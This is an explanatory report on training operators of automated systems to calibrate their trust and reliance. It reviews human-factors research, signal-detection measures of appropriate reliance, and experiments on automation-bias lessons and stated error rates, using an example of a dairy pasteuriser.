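# Trust training for automation operators: effects on reliance and how long they last

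## What trust training tries to change

Trust training teaches operators of automated systems when to rely on the automation and when to overrule it. It is part of human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and its trainees include pilots, drivers, air traffic controllers and plant operators. The training ranges from a page of text about a system's error rate to hours in a simulator where the automation is deliberately made to fail. It aims to change operators' trust in the automation and, through that trust, how they use it.

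For example, an operator in a dairy might supervise a pasteuriser, the equipment that heats milk to kill bacteria. A diagnostic aid monitors the temperatures, flows and pumps, sounds an alert when it detects a fault, and displays the likely cause. Its diagnosis is right about nine times in ten. She can check it against the raw gauges in about a minute, but she also has two other production lines to look after. One day the aid displays "blocked valve" when a pump is actually failing. She works on the valve without checking the pump gauge, and the pump burns out. This is over-reliance. Under-reliance follows a week later, when the aid, which is as accurate as before, correctly displays "pump failing". Remembering the burnt-out pump, she dismisses the message, looks for another cause and loses the batch.

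Real operators have made both mistakes. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review on which most later work builds, Lee and See cite the crash of an Airbus A320 whose pilots trusted the autopilot and did not take over. They also cite the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned and then ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, they describe some operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined the potential gains. Parasuraman and Riley had already named these failures in *Humans and Automation* (1997), calling overreliance misuse and underreliance disuse.

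### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See define trust as the operator's attitude that the aid will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose. Reliance is behaviour. The dairy operator relies on the aid when she acts on its diagnosis, and also when she leaves it to monitor the pasteuriser while she works on another line. Earlier writers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable or the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See chose to define it as an attitude because including behaviour in the definition obscures the other causes of behaviour. The distinction also has a practical basis, which Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust in automated vehicles*: an observer can see whether a driver has left the car to steer but cannot observe trust directly.

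Calibration is the match between an operator's trust and what the aid can do. If the aid gets about one diagnosis in ten wrong, an operator who expects that error rate has well-calibrated trust. If she expects no errors she overtrusts the aid, and if she expects five in ten she distrusts it. Her trust can match the aid's average accuracy without matching its accuracy on each task. Suppose the aid nearly always identifies pump faults but does little better than chance on faulty sensors. An operator who trusts both kinds of diagnosis about equally has what Lee and See call poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in her trust. They also describe trust by its specificity, which is whether it attaches to a particular function of the aid or to the whole system, and whether it follows changes in capability from one moment to the next. Good calibration,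 resolution and specificity should produce appropriate reliance, in which the operator follows the aid when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

Two further terms describe how over-reliance comes about. Complacency means checking the automation less than the task requires, as when the dairy operator looks at the gauges once an hour but should look every ten minutes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on the aid's output instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. The operator makes an omission error if the milk cools, the aid gives no alert, and she fails to notice even though the thermometer is in plain view. She makes a commission error if she works on the valve because the aid displayed the wrong cause.

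The psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues produced both errors in the laboratory. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes how participants followed a mistaken computer prompt even when it contradicted instruments they knew to be foolproof. The researchers also presented events that showed on the gauges but drew no prompt, and compared these participants with a group that saw the same events without the computer aid. The group with the aid was less vigilant.

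In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments on complacency and automation bias and concluded that attention plays a central part in both. They found that complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This would be a serious objection to trust training if the goal were to prevent such errors entirely, but training that only made them rarer would still be worth having.

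### Why trust and reliance come apart

Lee and See say that trust guides reliance without determining it, and the experiments in their review suggest several reasons. Training that corrects an operator's trust may therefore not be enough to correct their reliance on automation.

Reliance also depends on self-confidence, because operators compare the automation with themselves. In experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray, operators with high confidence in their own control and low trust in the system tended towards manual control, while those with low self-confidence were more inclined to use the automatic controller. Kantowitz and colleagues found something similar with a car navigation aid, whose errors reduced trust and reliance more among people driving in a city they knew. The comparison can be biased: in an experiment by Liu, Fuld and Wickens, people had more confidence in their own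 ability than in automation that was modelled on their behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did.

Workload matters at least as much. Participants whose only job was to monitor an automated system detected almost all of its failures, but those who also had other tasks and were monitoring a highly reliable system missed many. Parasuraman and his colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments with experienced pilots and with rare faults, which they ran to check whether inexperience or an unrealistically high failure rate explained the result. The dairy operator might therefore trust the aid equally on quiet and busy days but check it only on quiet ones.

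An operator who accepts a diagnosis without checking it may not be wrong to do so. Checking takes time, and Moray argued that an operator who samples a reliable system only occasionally may be striking the best balance between the effort of looking and the chance of a failure. She is complacent only if the task required the check. Incentives can also outweigh trust. In *A Process Model of Trust in Automation*, Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton found that participants ignored how the automation behaved and responded only to the rate of alarms. The researchers attributed this to a simple reward structure in which trusting the automation carried no explicit penalty. Walker and colleagues think Lee and See's model also leaves out the operator's sense of control, her belief that she can take over again if she needs to.

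People who are trusting by temperament may, surprisingly, be better at detecting automation failures. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a questionnaire to measure people's general tendency towards complacency. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4 per cent of the failures and low scorers 18.7 per cent. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. On this evidence, trainers cannot count on making operators more watchful simply by making them less trusting.

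### The chain from training to outcome

Trust training assumes a causal chain, and any link in it can fail. The training changes what operators believe about the system, their beliefs change their trust, their trust changes how often they check the system and follow it, and the checking and following change the outcome. The middle of this chain comes from Lee and See, who took it from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in whose framework beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow.

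A briefing may not change operators' beliefs. Lee and See warn that making information available does not ensure appropriate trust, because people process it through analogy and feeling as well as analysis. Formal training also competes with what operators hear from colleagues. People usually respond more slowly to warnings after experiencing false alarms, but Bliss, Dunn and Fuller counteracted this effect with gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred.

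Operators' trust in an automated aid may not match their beliefs about it, even when those beliefs are correct. Correct beliefs can help. Lee and See report that Wickens and colleagues gave pilots predictions about aircraft that were only partly reliable, and that knowing this helped the pilots calibrate their trust. But other things also affect trust. When Yeh and Wickens made the imagery in a target-detection display more realistic, participants trusted the automated cues more and relied on them more. In process-control experiments, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one. An operator could therefore know an aid's exact error rate and still distrust it because she cannot predict when the errors will occur.

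Workload, self-confidence and the effort of checking can keep a change in trust from changing behaviour. Our dairy operator might leave a course knowing exactly where the aid is weak, yet check it no more than before because she has three lines to watch. Her behaviour can also change without a change in trust. If a supervisor orders her to read the pump gauge before every repair, she will check more but may trust the aid as much as she did before. Better checking after a course therefore does not prove that the course worked through trust.

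Changing how much an operator relies on an aid may not improve the outcome. If the aid is right nine times in ten, an operator who only becomes more suspicious and rejects diagnoses at random will, on average, reject nine correct ones for every wrong one. More checking helps only if she can read the gauges well enough to find the error and the checking doesn't take time from a more urgent task.

Reliance also affects the operator's beliefs, because using the system gives her experience of it. Lee and See note that an operator who distrusts an automatic controller will tend not to use it, so she learns little about how well it works and her trust has no chance to grow. The problem is worst with automation that carries out actions, such as running a pump, because she can watch it work only by handing over control. A slight difference in initial trust can lead one operator to use the automation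 all the time and another never to use it, so early training that shifts trust slightly can have a larger effect on later reliance, whether helpful or harmful.

### Where the ideas came from

Thomas Sheridan and others suggested in the 1970s and 1980s that trust might govern how people relate to automation, as it governs how they relate to each other. Bonnie Muir developed the idea and tested it, first alone and then with Moray, on simplified simulations of process plants that kept the essential elements of the real systems. She had expected trust to grow in the order that psychologists had described for close personal relationships, from predictability through dependability to faith. Muir and Moray (1996) found nearly the opposite. Their operators, who had read a written description of what the automation was for, began with faith and only later developed a sense of its dependability and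 predictability. For training, this suggests that a document can create trust before the operator has any experience to justify it. Muir and Moray also found that an automated system's worst behaviour tended to determine how much operators trusted it, and that operators monitored highly trusted automation less.

Lee and Moray (1992) had operators run a simulated pasteurisation system and rate their trust in it as faults came and went. Trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually, though not always completely. It was fairly specific: a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently. In 1994 they analysed trust as a quantity that changes over time and found that a first-order differential equation could account for the changes. In its simplest form such an equation reads

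$$\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T^{*} - T}{\tau}$$

where $T$ is the present level of trust, $T^{*}$ the level towards which current experience pushes it, and $\tau$ a time constant that sets the pace. Trust moves fastest just after the change and then ever more slowly; after one time constant about 37 per cent of the gap remains. Lee and Moray's time-series model accounted for between 60 and 86 per cent of the variance in the overall pattern of operators' reliance. If trust does behave like this, whatever level a course has instilled should drift towards the level that daily experience supports.

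It is unclear how far the plant studies generalise. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, call the 1992 experiment seminal but observe that process control is an idiosyncratic task. Consumer devices seldom demand continuous, intense monitoring, and their failures seldom lead to job loss or injury. This limitation matters less for the operators in this report, whose work often involves such monitoring and such risks.

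None of these experiments tried to train operators. In 1997 Marvin Cohen, Raja Parasuraman, Daniel Serfaty and Robert Andes proposed a way to do so in the report *Trust in Decision Aids: A Model and a Training Strategy*. Later presentations of Cohen's work treat trust as a kind of argument, in which the operator reaches a conclusion about how the aid will perform on grounds that she can state, test against the evidence and abandon if necessary. Lee and See credit this line of work with the concept of resolution, and with the point that an operator who distinguishes situations precisely will trust more appropriately. On this view, training should teach the operator to recognise the conditions in which the aid does well or badly, rather than raise or lower her general level of trust. The dairy operator, for example, would learn to accept a pump diagnosis quickly but to check one that depends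 on a doubtful sensor. By 2000 Cohen was applying the approach to the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, a decision aid for helicopter crews.

Lee and See's 2004 review gave the field its common vocabulary and a goal, phrased as a rule for designers: aim for appropriate trust, not greater trust. Their advice on training follows from three kinds of information that can support trust: performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). They wrote that operators should learn all three, along with how particular situations change what the automation can do, and that retraining should address any gossip that has spread since the earlier training. They derived much of this from their model of trust and called their guidance tentative.

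Parts of the framework are dated. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, argue that Lee and See had mechanical automation in mind, such as a robotic arm on an assembly line, and that their model neglects questions about relationships that arise when systems converse and negotiate with workers. They keep calibration as the goal, as do Walker and colleagues, who complain that some researchers still try to maximize trust, whatever the technology.

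Trainers have tried to reach that goal in four main ways. Information training uses a briefing or manual to explain how reliable the automation is, how it works and where it fails. Failure exposure makes the automation fail during practice, so that trainees first experience a failure when it can do no harm. Team-building exercises, adapted from those used with human teams, have operators and an autonomous teammate, a machine that acts on its own within a shared task, agree on matters such as goals and roles before they start. Hands-on practice lets drivers and working operators learn a system's limits by using it, on the job or in a simulator.

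## How to measure calibration separately from the amount of reliance

All these kinds of training can change how much operators trust an aid or how often they follow it, but neither change shows that the operators have become better calibrated. If average trust falls after a course, it may have moved towards the aid's real reliability or away from it. Even if average trust matches the aid's reliability, individual operators may be poorly calibrated. For example, if an aid is right in 80 of 100 cases, an operator who expects it to be right in all 100 and another who expects 60 are both wrong, although their average expectation is 80.

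Average reliance has a similar flaw, because it doesn't show whether the answers an operator followed were right. This aid is right in 80 of 100 cases. An operator who follows it in 80 cases might have followed all the right answers and rejected all the wrong ones, or she might have followed 60 right answers and all 20 wrong ones.

### Two rates and the gap between them

To tell these operators apart, a researcher has to know when the aid was right and count its right and wrong answers separately. Under-reliance lowers P(follow | aid right), the share of the aid's right answers that the operator follows. Over-reliance raises P(follow | aid wrong), the share of its wrong answers that the operator follows. For an aid that sounds alarms, silence also counts as an answer. Separate rates for alarms and silences distinguish commission errors from omission errors.

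An operator who can tell right answers from wrong ones will show a wide gap between the two rates. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, measures the gap as sensitivity, written d′:

$$d' = z\big(P(\text{follow} \mid \text{right})\big) - z\big(P(\text{follow} \mid \text{wrong})\big)$$

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. The theory assumes that the operator finds each of the aid's answers more or less credible. Her impressions of right answers form one bell curve and those of wrong answers form another, and d′ is the distance between their peaks. She follows an answer when its credibility passes some threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she follows more of both the right and wrong answers, but d′ stays the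 same.

The position of the threshold is her general willingness to follow. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply both measures to people who take advice from AI systems and calculate the threshold as

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z\big(P(\text{follow} \mid \text{right})\big) + z\big(P(\text{follow} \mid \text{wrong})\big)\big]$$

A negative c means the person tends to accept advice whatever its quality, and a positive c means she tends to reject it.

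### A worked example

Suppose two hypothetical courses train operators who use the aid that is right in 80 of 100 cases. Before training, the operators follow nearly all of its answers. In this example, rejecting a wrong answer always leads to the correct outcome, and rejecting a right one never does.

| | Before training | After Training A | After Training B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed (of 80) | 76 | 51 | 75 |
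| Wrong answers followed (of 20) | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| P(follow \| aid right) | 95% | 64% | 94% |
| P(follow \| aid wrong) | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.79 |
| Threshold, c | −1.46 | −0.18 | −0.64 |
| Correct outcomes (of 100) | 78 | 61 | 87 |

Training A makes operators more suspicious of the aid without improving d′. They follow 50 per cent of its wrong answers, down from 90, but they also reject 29 right answers, up from 4, and correct outcomes fall from 78 to 61. A researcher who measured only over-reliance would call this a success. After Training B, operators reject ten more wrong answers than before training and only one more right one, so they have learned something about when the aid fails.

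Subtracting one rate from the other would hide Training A's failure, because the difference grows from 5 percentage points to about 14, which looks like progress. Rates near 100 per cent have little room to differ. Converting them to z-scores corrects for this if the two distributions are roughly normal and equally wide.

*Beyond Recommender* (2024) reports an experiment on the roles an AI system can play in a decision, with a result similar to Training A's. Casting the system as a devil's advocate reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, whether the system performed well or badly.

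A general increase in reliance can also look like better calibration. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with advice that was right three times in four. One group saw only the overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation for each. The second group followed more of the right advice (77.4 per cent against 67.8) but also more of the wrong advice (64.6 against 56.2). Its accuracy was higher, at 66.9 per cent against 61.8, because right advice was more common, though either group would have scored 75 per cent by accepting all the advice. The difference in d′ was small, as it works out at about 0.38 against 0.31. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* concludes that the richer displays made people agree more without helping them to spot errors.

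The amount of reliance still matters. Before training, the operators in the worked example got 78 cases right, but they would have got 80 right if they had never overruled the aid. With discrimination as weak as theirs, following almost all of the aid's answers is the best policy when all errors are equally serious. Training A becomes worthwhile if following a wrong answer is more than about three times as serious as rejecting a right one, because it prevents 8 errors of the first kind and adds 25 of the second. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates the loss from relying too much or too little from the loss from failing to tell cases apart. A course might reduce either loss, and a report on it should state which.

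Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), in *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, note that operators often under-rely on alarm systems in this way, so that human and alarm together detect problems less well than the alarm would alone. Sensitivity (d′) in that comparison is the ability to tell a real problem from a harmless event, but d′ in another study may measure something else.

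### What the operator would have done alone

The two rates also have a weakness, because an operator can agree with an aid without relying on it. Suppose an operator ignores the aid, chooses between two possible faults by reading the gauges, and is right 85 per cent of the time. If her errors are independent of the aid's, she will agree with 85 per cent of its right answers and 15 per cent of its wrong ones. Her d′ is then about 2.07, which is higher than the d′ after Training B. Teaching her to read the gauges better would raise her d′ without changing her trust in the aid.

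Researchers can guard against this by testing operators without the aid, or by asking for an answer before showing the aid's. The first answer lets them look only at cases where the aid contradicted the operator. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 asked people for an answer before showing the advice and again afterward. Many of them used two measures proposed by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the right answer when they were wrong and the aid was right, and relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the aid was wrong.

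Berger and colleagues looked at such disagreements in ten datasets of more than 41,000 judgements, on tasks from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. People adopted correct advice that contradicted them in 34 per cent of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80 per cent. Those overall rates imply a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, meaning that people could barely tell good advice from bad and mostly stuck with their first answer. In a task where the AI system was 87 per cent accurate and people alone were 51 per cent accurate, simply taking more advice would have helped.

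However, the procedure changes the task. On a normal shift, an operator would see the aid's diagnosis first. If she has already committed to "pump failure", she may treat the aid's "blocked valve" as a challenge. The procedure also changes what over-reliance means. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) follows Schemmer and colleagues in counting over-reliance only when a person abandons a right answer for a wrong one. This definition excludes an operator who had no idea what was wrong and accepted a false diagnosis.

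Reliable aids seldom fail, which also makes an operator's discrimination hard to measure. In the worked example, following 17 wrong answers instead of 18 would raise d′ from 0.36 to 0.61, so 20 failures are too few to judge one operator. A rate of 0 or 100 per cent has no finite z. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) applies a common remedy, replacing a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 100 per cent with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases. With a single failure, both formulas give 50 per cent, so the operator gets the same score whether she caught the failure or missed it. Researchers who stage one failure per trainee therefore have to compare groups and can say little about any one person's discrimination.

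### What the usual instruments miss

Trust questionnaires ask operators how far they agree with statements about a system and add up the answers. The total measures the operators' attitude but not the quality of the system. *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, a study of flight-path decisions in hazardous weather, uses a popular 12-item scale and describes high totals as overtrust and low ones as distrust. But a high total is appropriate if the tool is excellent, and even a middling one is too high if the tool is useless. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) likewise criticizes much of the field for measuring trust as one overall self-report, although calibration changes as people gain experience. Scales can also conflict with each other, as two did in a study of drone teams described in a later section.

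It would be more useful to ask the operator how many of the aid's next 100 diagnoses she expects to be right. Her answer could be compared directly with the aid's record because both are in the same units. Asking separately about pump faults and sensor faults would also measure resolution, though these questions would still measure her beliefs and not her trust.

A single rating is quick enough to repeat many times during a task. Holland, Perry and Neyedli used one to follow trust as an aid's reliability changed in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (2024). They recruited 139 people online and analysed 80, after excluding those whose unaided answers were too close to guessing. Participants judged whether an image held more blue or more orange squares, which were split 51 to 49. They gave a first answer, saw the aid's recommendation, and gave a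 final answer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, the aid's reliability rose from 50 to 100 per cent for one group of 40 and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other. Every ten trials, participants used a slider to rate their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system". Holland and colleagues measured dependence as how often participants switched to the aid's answer when it differed from their first.

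Dependence followed reliability, tending to rise by about two percentage points per block in the first group and fall by about three in the second. These changes were modest, and neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was (F = 6.21, p < .001). Trust did not differ detectably between the groups, either overall (p = .82) or in how it changed over the blocks (p = .74). A trainer who looked only at the trust ratings would have missed the change in behaviour.

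The study does not prove that trust stayed the same, since a small difference could escape a one-item rating with 40 people in each group. An earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, with a similar task, found that trust fell in both groups. Nor does it show that participants learned to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, because the dependence measure combines the two. Their final accuracy also tracked the aid's reliability, but this would happen even if nobody adjusted to it. If someone is right with probability p alone, and switches in a fixed share s of disagreements whatever the aid's reliability r, then, provided that her errors are independent of the aid's, her final accuracy is

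$$p + s\,(r - p)$$

If p is 70 per cent and s is 40 per cent, her accuracy rises from 62 to 82 per cent as the aid's accuracy rises from 50 to 100 per cent, even though she uses the aid in the same way.

Asking people to assess their own calibration is even less informative. Rehman (2026), in *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, asked 342 AI users in South Korea about a system of their choice, including whether their trust matched its performance. People who trusted their system more also thought their trust was better calibrated, and the association was strong (standardised coefficient 0.631). Rehman acknowledges that they may have been confident in their trust even where it was excessive. He could not check this because he had no record of how well the systems performed or which type each person had chosen.

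Many researchers count how often people agree with the aid or switch to its answer. Raees and Papangelis found each of these measures in 8 of the 22 experiments they examined, and point out that neither depends on whether the advice was right. Researchers who did account for whether it was right often measured only over-reliance or only under-reliance. Of the 22 experiments, 13 reported a measure of over-reliance and only 8 reported one of under-reliance.

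Counting agreement has also blurred the difference between trust and reliance. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, say that researchers define trust calibration and appropriate reliance differently but measure them in largely the same way, by changing how trustworthy a system is and recording how often people follow it. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, trace this practice to a 1994 paper by Bauhs and Cooke, who defined trust calibration as the relation between users' reliance and a system's reliability. In Bauhs and Cooke's own experiment, however, information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but hardly affected their willingness to take its advice. A claim that some training "calibrated trust" may therefore rest on a questionnaire, on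 behaviour, or on a count that doesn't show whether either trust or reliance was calibrated.

A researcher can also record which gauges operators look at and compare this with what the task required. The Berlin experiments on failure exposure measured verification this way. The standard has to allow for the time that checking takes. Suppose a check takes our dairy operator one minute and always reveals an error, and an uncaught error loses her 30 minutes. If the aid is wrong about pumps 2 per cent of the time, a check saves 0.6 minutes on average, which is less than it takes. If the aid is wrong about sensors half the time, a check saves 15 minutes on average. She should therefore check every sensor diagnosis and no pump diagnoses. If the two kinds are equally common, an operator who checks a random half of each makes the same number of checks but catches only about half as many errors.

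An operator can get a perfect score for checking without understanding what she looked at. If she reads the right gauge but misinterprets it, she will score well and still follow the wrong diagnosis. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a poor interface, lapses of attention or gaps in training can stop people from noticing a relevant cue.

### Whether trust should be the target at all

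If trust and reliance are so loosely related, trainers might do better to train and measure behaviour instead of trust. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that correlated the two and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low, so more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, points out that dependence also varies with the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and previous experience. On this view, a course should be judged by whether it raises d′, whatever happens to trust scores.

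Defenders of trust can argue that a low correlation between trust and reliance across people is weak evidence about how the two are related within one person. Two operators may mark 60 and 80 on a rating scale for the same attitude, yet each may rely on the aid more when her own trust rises. Muir and Moray found a high correlation between trust and use in their simulated plants, where operators used the automation they trusted and took manual control when they distrusted it. Those operators could hand over control and take it back, so trust probably influenced their behaviour more than it influences a forced choice about coloured squares.

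If operators check the aid more after a course, their trust ratings and expectations may also show whether they see the aid differently or are only obeying an instruction. These two effects might last for different lengths of time. Where failures are too rare to estimate P(follow | aid wrong) on the job, asking operators where they expect the aid to fail may be the only practical test.

These are good reasons to measure trust alongside behaviour, but not instead of it. The objection is right that for most operators success means appropriate reliance.

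Behavioural measures need an independent record of the right answer, and Benk and Sokol think many decisions lack one. They accept calibration for well-defined problems but object to using it where the goals and options are uncertain. The two rates apply to the dairy aid's diagnoses because a pump has either failed or not. If the aid also recommended which production line to shut down first, managers might disagree about the right answer even afterwards, and neither rate could be calculated.

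## Telling operators what the automation can and cannot do

The simplest way to train trust is to tell operators about the automation before they use it. A briefing costs little and needs no simulator. Researchers have used briefings alone with students in simulated cockpits, some of the trainees in the Berlin experiments on failure exposure, and people about to work with an error-prone autonomous teammate.

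The content of a briefing determines what it can improve. If a supervisor tells our dairy operator only that the diagnostic aid sometimes makes mistakes, she has a reason to check its diagnoses but doesn't know how often to check or which ones. If he adds that the aid is right nine times in ten, she can choose sensibly how often to check, and she is less likely to give up on the aid after one burnt-out pump. But knowing the aid's overall accuracy can only move her threshold. To raise her d′, she needs to know the conditions in which the aid fails, which is what Cohen wanted training to teach.

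Explaining why the aid errs could help an operator more than listing its known errors, because she can apply the explanation to cases that nobody has listed. If she knows that the aid infers pump faults from the flow readings, she can work out that a stuck flow meter will make its diagnoses unreliable. A lesson about automation bias may lead her to check the aid more, but because it covers her own behavior, she won't learn from it where the aid makes mistakes.

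### Warnings and lessons about automation bias

Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues tested both warnings and lessons on students who performed simplified flight tasks at a computer. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the experiments. In the experiment that Aviation Today covered, 80 students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched a map and a set of gauges. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or recommend the wrong response, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and recommended the wrong response to another six.

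The students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65 per cent. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, whereas students without it missed 0.18 of the same six.

Ignorance doesn't explain these errors, because all the students with the aid remembered that the gauges were accurate. They also over-relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they thought about 82 per cent of its directives were right, when the true figure was 94. The experiment can't show whether the warning helped, because every student who had the aid received it.

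The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those without it, because it helped them with the 88 events it handled properly.

Skitka also asked the students about their attitudes after the task. Those who felt that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds, and this feeling correlated at 0.66 with commission errors. The answers about reliability are harder to interpret because Skitka writes that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but in the accompanying table, students who estimated more wrong directives, and so thought the aid less reliable, tended to make fewer errors. Since the students answered afterwards, they may also have been describing how they had behaved rather than a belief that had guided them.

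Another experiment in the series tested training directly. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and all of them were told that the aid was good but imperfect. One group was told that they could check its directives against the gauges and map, and a second group that they must. A third group received the same order as the second and also a short lesson. In it, students learned that people tend to over-rely on decision aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to prevent them by watching the instruments even when the aid was silent and verifying every directive.

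| Instructions | Wrong directives followed (of 6) | P(follow \| aid wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 | 64% |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 | 55% |
| "You must verify", plus the lesson | 2.59 | 43% |

The lesson group made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the others. The reduction was about three-quarters of a standard deviation relative to the first group, which is large for a few minutes of talk. The order to verify had no significant effect on its own, and neither did a second crew member or the word "Verify" displayed beside each directive. Nothing the researchers tried changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), the journal article on the experiment, also reports that the lesson reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

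A likely reason for the split is that a commission error begins with a message on the screen, which can remind a student of the lesson. In an omission error no message appears, so she has to keep scanning the gauges throughout the flight to catch the event. The joystick task competes for her attention, and a lesson doesn't give her any more of it.

It is less clear how the lesson reduced commission errors. According to Skitka, people may make these errors either by acting on a directive without looking at the gauges or by looking and then discounting what they see. The lesson might have countered either, and the button presses the researchers recorded cannot distinguish between them.

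Skitka also doesn't give the share of right directives that each group followed. The lesson might therefore have worked like Training A in the earlier worked example, by making students warier of all directives, right or wrong. The 80-student experiment, in which students with the aid responded correctly to about 94 per cent of the events that it handled properly, gives an idea of how much the missing figure matters. If the lesson left that 94 per cent unchanged while it cut the share of wrong directives followed from 64 to 43 per cent, d′ would rise from about 1.2 to 1.8. If the lesson also lowered the 94 per cent to 85, d′ would not change. Over 100 events like those in the 80-student experiment, students would then lose about eight right responses and avoid little more than one wrong one.

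The better outcome is more plausible on this task. The gauges were always accurate, so a student who checked a correct directive would see it confirmed. Checking could keep her from responding correctly only if it took too long, because a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. Operators with unreliable instruments would not have this protection.

### Can training prevent automation bias?

Parasuraman and Manzey conclude in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training cannot prevent automation bias. In these experiments, the lesson reduced commission errors by about a third but did not prevent them. Students who had just heard a description of such errors still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives. The lesson did not reduce omission errors, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's emphasis on attention.

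The evidence for the lesson is also limited. It comes from one experiment with students, in which the researchers gave the lesson and then tested for exactly the errors it had described. The students had no experience of the job, and no real aircraft was at risk. Experience may not help much, though, because pilots in two-person crews also showed automation bias in a companion study at NASA Ames.

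For the dairy, this suggests that a supervisor who wants fewer commission errors should explain the error and how it happens, not just tell the operator to verify. If he is worried about faults that the aid doesn't report, he probably needs to change her workload or routine, for example by scheduling times to read the gauges.

### Stated error rates

Telling operators how often the aid errs is more precise than warning them that it can err. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tested the effect of adding an error rate to a general warning. Their 70 participants, from a Canadian university, searched sonar images of the seabed for mines with the help of an automated target recognition system, which drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The researchers told all the participants that the system was imperfect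 and showed them examples of its right and wrong outputs. They also told one group how often to expect false alarms. Nobody received feedback during the main task, so the groups differed only in their briefing.

The system had two settings, and every participant used both. At the high setting it sounded alarms more readily, so it gave more false alarms and missed fewer mines. The researchers balanced the errors so that it was right equally often at both settings. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the researchers' counts.

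| | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms (50 images without a mine) | 6 | 12 |
| Missed mines (50 images with a mine) | 11 | 5 |
| Right answers (100 images) | 83 | 83 |
| Share of alarms that were right | 87% | 79% |
| Share of silences that were right | 80% | 88% |

An operator who knows only that the system is right 83 times in 100 has no reason to treat the settings differently. The false-alarm rate is more useful because it helps her decide which output to doubt. She should be quicker to question an alarm at the high setting and silence at the low setting.

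Participants who didn't know the rate reported mines more readily at the high setting. Their average threshold for reporting a mine, on the same scale as c, was 1.01 at the high setting and 1.12 at the low setting, so they seem to have accepted some of the system's extra alarms. The informed participants' threshold hardly changed (1.09 at the high setting and 1.12 at the low), which suggests that they discounted those alarms.

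This did not make them better at finding mines. Sensitivity, the ability to tell images with a mine from images without one, did not differ significantly between the groups. Neither group did better with the system than without it. Across all participants, accuracy was 81 per cent at the low setting and 82 per cent at the high one, compared with 84 per cent without the system after some practice. The system alone would have scored 83 per cent.

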